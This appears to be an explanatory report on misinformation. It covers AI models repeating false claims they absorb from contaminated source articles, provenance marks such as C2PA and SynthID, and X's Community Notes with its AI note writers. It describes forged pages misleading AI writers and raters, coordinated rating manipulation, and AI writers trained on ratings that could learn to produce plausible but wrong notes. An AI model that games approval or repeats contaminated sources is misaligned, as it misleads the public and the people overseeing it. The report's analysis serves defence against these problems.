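Returning the articles increased the share of articles that contained the false claim by 7.29 percentage points and reduced the share that endorsed it by 8.33 points. The NASA briefing took place in Washington, but all eight final articles about it mentioned the false location, Houston, without endorsing or rejecting it. A typical sentence was "Most community posts place the event in Houston".

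Because that sentence accurately describes the models' sources, the next writer can cite its count of unreliable reports as a fact. A fact-checker that reads the sentence may take it as a summary of independent evidence, even though the reports could all come from one person.

The evidence for an increase in false claims is fairly weak, because six of the seven extra articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. The other three models already repeated the false claim in nearly every article, which left little room for an increase. The main result may be how common the false claims were in both branches. Models that read mostly false reports and aren't told to check anything will usually repeat the false version.

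Liu also tried to stop the errors by editing the returned articles. For example, Liu changed "Place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location" and left the true version unchanged. By the main count, 35 of 48 new articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it when the history was unedited, and 36 of 48 did so after the edits. In a second sample, the number was 36 with and without the edits. The models could still find Houston in the outside reports. Only some of the histories contained details that Liu could edit, so a small benefit would have been hard to see.

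### Is this the continued-influence effect?

Readers of the warehouse fire story often blame the gas cylinders even when they remember that the closet was empty. Liu's models similarly kept mentioning Houston without endorsing it. In both cases, a concrete detail persists after readers or models stop endorsing it, so asking only whether the claim is true would miss much of what remains.

The two cases are less alike than they look, though, because Liu's models received conflicting reports with no retraction. A person who had read the same reports could reasonably write that most of them named Houston. Another difference is that readers of the fire story use a claim to explain something rather than just mention it.

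According to the retrieval account, people remember a claim but forget that it was labeled untrue. In Liu's simulation, by contrast, returning the articles made the models more cautious overall, so the detail survived alongside language that distanced the writer from it. DeepSeek's model was an exception and endorsed the false claims more often. A later reader might still remember Houston and forget the distancing language, but the study did not include human readers.

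The most useful difference between people and the models in the simulation is where the error is stored. A person who has read about the gas cylinders remembers them, and nobody can delete that memory. The models did not learn between rounds, so the error could survive only in the text they read. Removing every copy would have eliminated it, but removing only some had almost no effect.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. Preprints.org could withdraw the bixonimania papers, but the sentence *Cureus* published is still online, and models trained between 2024 and 2026 may have learned the claim. If so, a correction has to compete with what they already learned, as it does in people.

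For a closer comparison, researchers could repeat the warehouse experiment with AI models, using an unfamiliar story and a control copy of each model that never reads the claim. They could then test whether giving the models another explanation helps as much as it helps people.

### Checking the news as it breaks

A model without fresh sources can be confidently wrong about recent events, as one of Google's Gemini models was about Charlie Kirk's death. Letting a model search the web should prevent many of these errors, but it also exposes the model to whatever people publish in the first few hours after an event.

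In Rani and colleagues' study, a search-connected chatbot misjudged 11% of an initial set of 55 ordinary news items. The sample is small, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 22%. The result is also probably a poor guide to breaking news, where a search finds fewer careful reports. Experiments by Aslett and colleagues showed that people who search online to check recent stories have similar trouble.

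The evidence on contamination suggests that a search-connected checker is weakest in the first hours after a shooting. At that point, the right verdict on most claims about the gunman is "not enough information", and reporters who could contradict a fabrication may not have reached the scene. Liu and colleagues found in their survey that fabricated evidence was especially damaging for claims with that correct verdict, and that systems were most vulnerable when nothing contradicted the fabrication.

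Counting sources also works badly early on, because many of the first articles repeat one post or one official statement. If that statement is wrong, forty sites may repeat the error within hours. The checker could instead find the earliest source, look for evidence of how that person knew, and report the claim as unconfirmed if it finds only one original source. It would then be slower to confirm true reports, which matters when a bridge has closed or a gunman is still at large.

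Researchers can miss this problem if they score accuracy only after the facts are settled. A chatbot that names the right suspect after an hour, based on an anonymous post, would be marked correct, even though it would have named an innocent person just as confidently if the post had been false. Researchers could test chatbots more fairly by saving their answers and sources every hour and comparing them with what a careful reporter could have established by then. The only correct answer would be "not yet known" while nobody could know who the gunman was.

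## Provenance marks and crowd-rated notes

Automated fact-checkers need information from outside the text to recognise a forged page, and people need outside information to recognise a well-forged photograph. Provenance marks supply some of this information by recording where a file came from or which tool made it. With crowd-rated notes, a platform shows a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

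### Signed records and watermarks

A signed record is a list of facts about a file's origin that travels with the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. According to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026), a C2PA record can show which camera took a picture, which software edited it and whether anyone used AI. The camera or program calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. If someone changes the picture without adding a new signed entry, the code no longer matches the file.

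A watermark is part of the content itself. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, hides a signal in an image's pixels, a video's frames or a recording's sound. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes the signal as imperceptible to people but designed to remain detectable even after someone crops, compresses or screenshots the file. A SynthID watermark exposed the fake Uber Eats badge.

| | Signed record (C2PA) | Watermark (SynthID) |
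|---|---|---|
| What finding it shows | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | A participating AI tool made or edited at least part of the file |
| What not finding it shows | Very little while most genuine files have no record | Very little if the forger could choose the tool |
| How it gets lost | A screenshot, or a website that removes the attached data | Heavy editing, or redrawing the picture with another AI tool |

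A camera's signature is good evidence that a camera took the picture, but not that the caption is true. An old signed photograph of another bakery's mouldy bread would still have a valid signature. A forger could also photograph an AI-made picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to prevent this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional. The signing system can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken.

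A watermark only weakens a picture's value as evidence. It may not even show that the picture is misleading, because someone might have used an AI tool only to brighten a genuine photograph. A guilty politician's ally could deliberately edit a genuine, incriminating photograph this way and then cite the watermark as proof of forgery.

A missing watermark is weaker evidence of authenticity than it seems. Suppose a photograph is as likely to be real as fake. If a detector recognises half of all fakes, finding no mark raises the chance that the photograph is real to 67%. But a determined forger will pick a tool that adds no mark. If the detector recognises only 5% of determined forgers' fakes, the chance rises to just 51%.

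A missing signature is stronger evidence that a photograph is fake when more genuine photographs are signed. Suppose a photograph has a 50% chance of being genuine before anyone checks for a signature. If cameras sign 5% of genuine photographs and no fakes, finding no signature lowers that chance to 49%. If they sign 90%, it falls to 9%. That would help newspapers with modern cameras but hurt a passer-by who films a beating on an old phone.

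Signatures could help most with documents. In the bribery example, the politician's own bank statement lowered belief in his guilt only from 12% to 11%, because a guilty man could easily have edited one. If the bank signed its statements, and a guilty man had a 5% chance of getting a clean one, perhaps because the money went to another account, a clean statement would lower belief to less than 1%.

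### How far the marks had spread by late 2026

Google opened a public SynthID detector on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Google says it has more than 180 billion marked items, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), and its partners include OpenAI and Nvidia. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the detector would work with Apple's models "soon".

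Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a clean scan can't prove a person made the file. The detector also doesn't allow bulk queries, so a newsroom can use it to check one suspicious picture but not to screen thousands.

Camera support is narrower. As of December 2026, Sony offers its signatures for still photographs but not for video. Genuine footage of a confession secretly filmed on a Sony camera would therefore have no signature.

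### What labels do to belief

A mark that only a detector can read affects ordinary readers only if a platform turns it into a visible label. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested such labels with 4,976 people in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" made it less believable whether it was true or false, though the effect was a third as large as that of labeling it "false." Distrusting every AI-written headline equally doesn't help a reader tell the true ones from the false ones.

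Labels can also change how much people believe unlabelled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings more believable. Adding "verified" marks to some true headlines removed this effect, presumably because a missing warning no longer suggested that somebody had checked the headline. Those warnings were about falsehood, so AI labels might work differently. But if AI labels have the same effect, labelling the output of four companies would make forgeries from other tools more convincing.

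People respond to the details of a signed record as well. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people social media posts with and without such records. The records often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when a record showed that a picture combined several images. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people stopped believing honest pictures. A newspaper whose software damages a record could therefore be worse off than one that never used records.

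The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. An anonymous forger has little reason to obey either rule, and the experiments with fake confessions suggest that a warning removes only part of a video's influence.

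Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) calls for similar labelling rules in Britain, with one consistent system across platforms. In a poll for the charity, only 3% of British adults said it was very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-made.

### How Community Notes picks a correction

Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each proposed correction as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The programme began as a pilot in 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar ones.

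Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula at the centre of the system. It predicts the rating that a user *u* gives a note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous this rater usually is. The product f_u × f_n measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint, which the system infers from past ratings. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. To appear publicly, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and must pass several other tests.

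Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning volunteers rate two notes. The left-leaning volunteers have a viewpoint of −1 and the right-leaning volunteers have a viewpoint of +1. Every volunteer would rate an average note 0.20.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 95% | 75% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 10% | 75% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 78% | 75% |
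| Helpfulness score, i_n | 0.325 | 0.55 |

The score is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, minus 0.20. Note A would win a simple vote, but only note B passes.

This calculation leaves out a safeguard against judging too early. The real system behaves as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. With this safeguard, Note B would score only 0.29 after ten ratings and would need 24 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed the other main tests and found that a third would qualify with more ratings like those they already had. Of those old enough to follow fully, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

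Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. Applied to past data, this rule would have added almost 36,000 notes. Raters from the general population judged them about as good as the notes that only X's system published.

### Accuracy, speed and reach

The published notes seem to be accurate, at least on health. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% of the notes were entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable topic because notes can link to large trials and public health agencies.

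Notes also reduce sharing once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found 46% fewer reposts after a note was attached and another that found 62% less spread. But notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note cuts the last fifth of the reposts by 46% to 62%, it prevents only 9% to 12% of the total. And 91% of posts with a proposed note never showed one.

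Notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte, while the typical professional fact-check in the 2022 American midterms came four days after a false story first appeared. This comparison makes notes look faster, because their delay is measured from each new post, even one that repeats an old story. Fortune (2025) reports that the research group DDIA put the average wait for a note much higher, at 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022. A few very late notes can raise an average like this a lot.

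These studies measured reposts and delays, not what readers believed after seeing a note. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that people trust notes more than generic misinformation flags, because a note explains what is wrong with the post.

### When raters can't agree on a vote count

A rule that requires raters to agree can block a correction even when the evidence is clear. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that Spencer Pratt, the main conservative challenger, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update. DiResta explains in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that the Associated Press's automated feed had added some candidates' votes a minute before the others'. When both additions are counted, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

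The county's records disproved the rumour, and a federal prosecutor appointed under Trump called it false. Volunteers and AI tools proposed 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes were right, and most had plenty of ratings, but X showed none of them.

X's AI drafting tool made a different mistake. It correctly confirmed that news sites had briefly displayed a batch with no votes for Pratt, but did not check whether he had really received none. A provenance mark would not have prevented this, because the screenshots were genuine.

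### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025, though only people rate the notes. Two months later, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that eight such accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer, an AI system that they built and X's parent company runs, wrote 52% by itself in June.

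Three studies compared how often X showed AI-written and human-written notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers the following spring. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts.

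| Study | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first two comparisons favour AI partly because AI writers chose from posts that users had already flagged, while people can write a note on anything. The third favours people because their notes usually came first and collected more ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes. When the same volunteer rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal in 71% of pairs, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%.

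Li and Bakker's AI note writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It had no access to reverse image search or a SynthID detector, so it could hardly investigate a suspicious picture. R Street Institute found that AI writers labelled the post as manipulated media in 39% of their notes, compared with 13% for human writers, and suggests that AI is naturally better at detecting altered images. But the writers chose these labels themselves, so the percentages don't show that the labels were correct.

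Volunteers most often reject AI notes as unnecessary, for example because the post was a joke. They also catch factual errors. CJR found that raters blocked one AI note written as if Trump had not returned to office. But a rejected draft can still do harm. In October 2025, an AI draft wrongly claimed that a video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X never published the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

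Since February 2026, volunteers have been able to suggest changes to notes drafted by X's AI, but this has not worked well so far. Although De and colleagues found that the revised versions were better than the first drafts, only 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached helpful status. The typical one had five raters, compared with 23 for a note written by a person.

### Too many notes, and raters with the same wrong source

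AI can write far more notes than volunteers can rate. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) warned of this before the first AI writers started. X sets each AI writer's daily limit by its record, which is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the number of its recent notes that enough people had a chance to rate. A record of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The Community Writer also deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings.

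These limits reward notes that raters like, which are not always accurate. X trains one of the Community Writer's models on past ratings. Li and colleagues warned that such training could produce notes that sound neutral and well researched but are wrong, with convincing sources for almost any claim.

Requiring both political sides to agree protects against one side's bias but not against a mistake they share. Suppose a false note cites a forged bank record that convinces 80% of the raters in each group. With the numbers in the earlier example, the note would score 0.60, higher than the honest note B. An invented eye disease might pass even more easily, since hardly anyone has a political reason to doubt it.

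X's checks offer limited protection against forged sources. Before an AI writer can publish, at least 95% of its last 50 notes must have links that open, but links to forged pages open too. The Community Writer also compares pictures in a post with those in the cited source. This can expose a mismatch, but not a forged source whose pictures match the post. Because one system now writes half of the visible notes, a forged page that it accepts could affect notes on many posts. Contaminated search results would reach both the writer and the raters who check its links.

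Attackers can also manipulate the ratings. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could keep helpful notes they had targeted from appearing. Accounts that pretend to hold opposing views could create false agreement.

### Which pictures to check first

There are too few checkers to review all the suspicious material, so someone has to decide what they check first. Guo and colleagues suggest that platforms build software to find pictures that look realistic, seem to prove the headline and may be AI-made, so that checkers can review those first. In their experiment, such pictures were the most persuasive but no harder to correct than others.

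Persuasiveness varies much less than audience size. Suppose ten thousand people see a convincing fake and rate their belief in it at 6 out of 10 on average, while a million people see a poor one and rate theirs at 3. The poor fake creates about 50 times as much false belief in total. A good queue would therefore rank fakes by persuasiveness multiplied by the number of viewers and by the harm that a false belief could do.

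Most realistic pictures that seem to prove their headline are probably genuine. If 2% of them are fake, a checker will examine 49 real photographs for every forgery, unless software can pick out the fakes. The AI models that Tan and colleagues tested missed nearly all the images from one of the strongest generators. A watermark detector could find more fakes, but only if the forger used a tool that adds the watermark.

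Evidence strength is more likely than realism to remain a useful criterion. As image generators improve, nearly every fake will look realistic, so realism will no longer distinguish urgent cases from others. A picture that would almost settle a question if it were genuine will still be worth checking, because confirming a real picture is as valuable as exposing a fake. People rated the pictures in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, so nobody yet knows how well software could judge evidence strength.

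The Community Writer already uses a different order. It starts with the posts that have the most user requests for a note, and its software predicts which posts will get a note that raters find helpful. In the largest of its four feeds, the software lets through only 17% of posts. This saves the volunteers' time, but a rumour like the one about Pratt's votes would probably rank low, because raters agreed on none of the notes about it.
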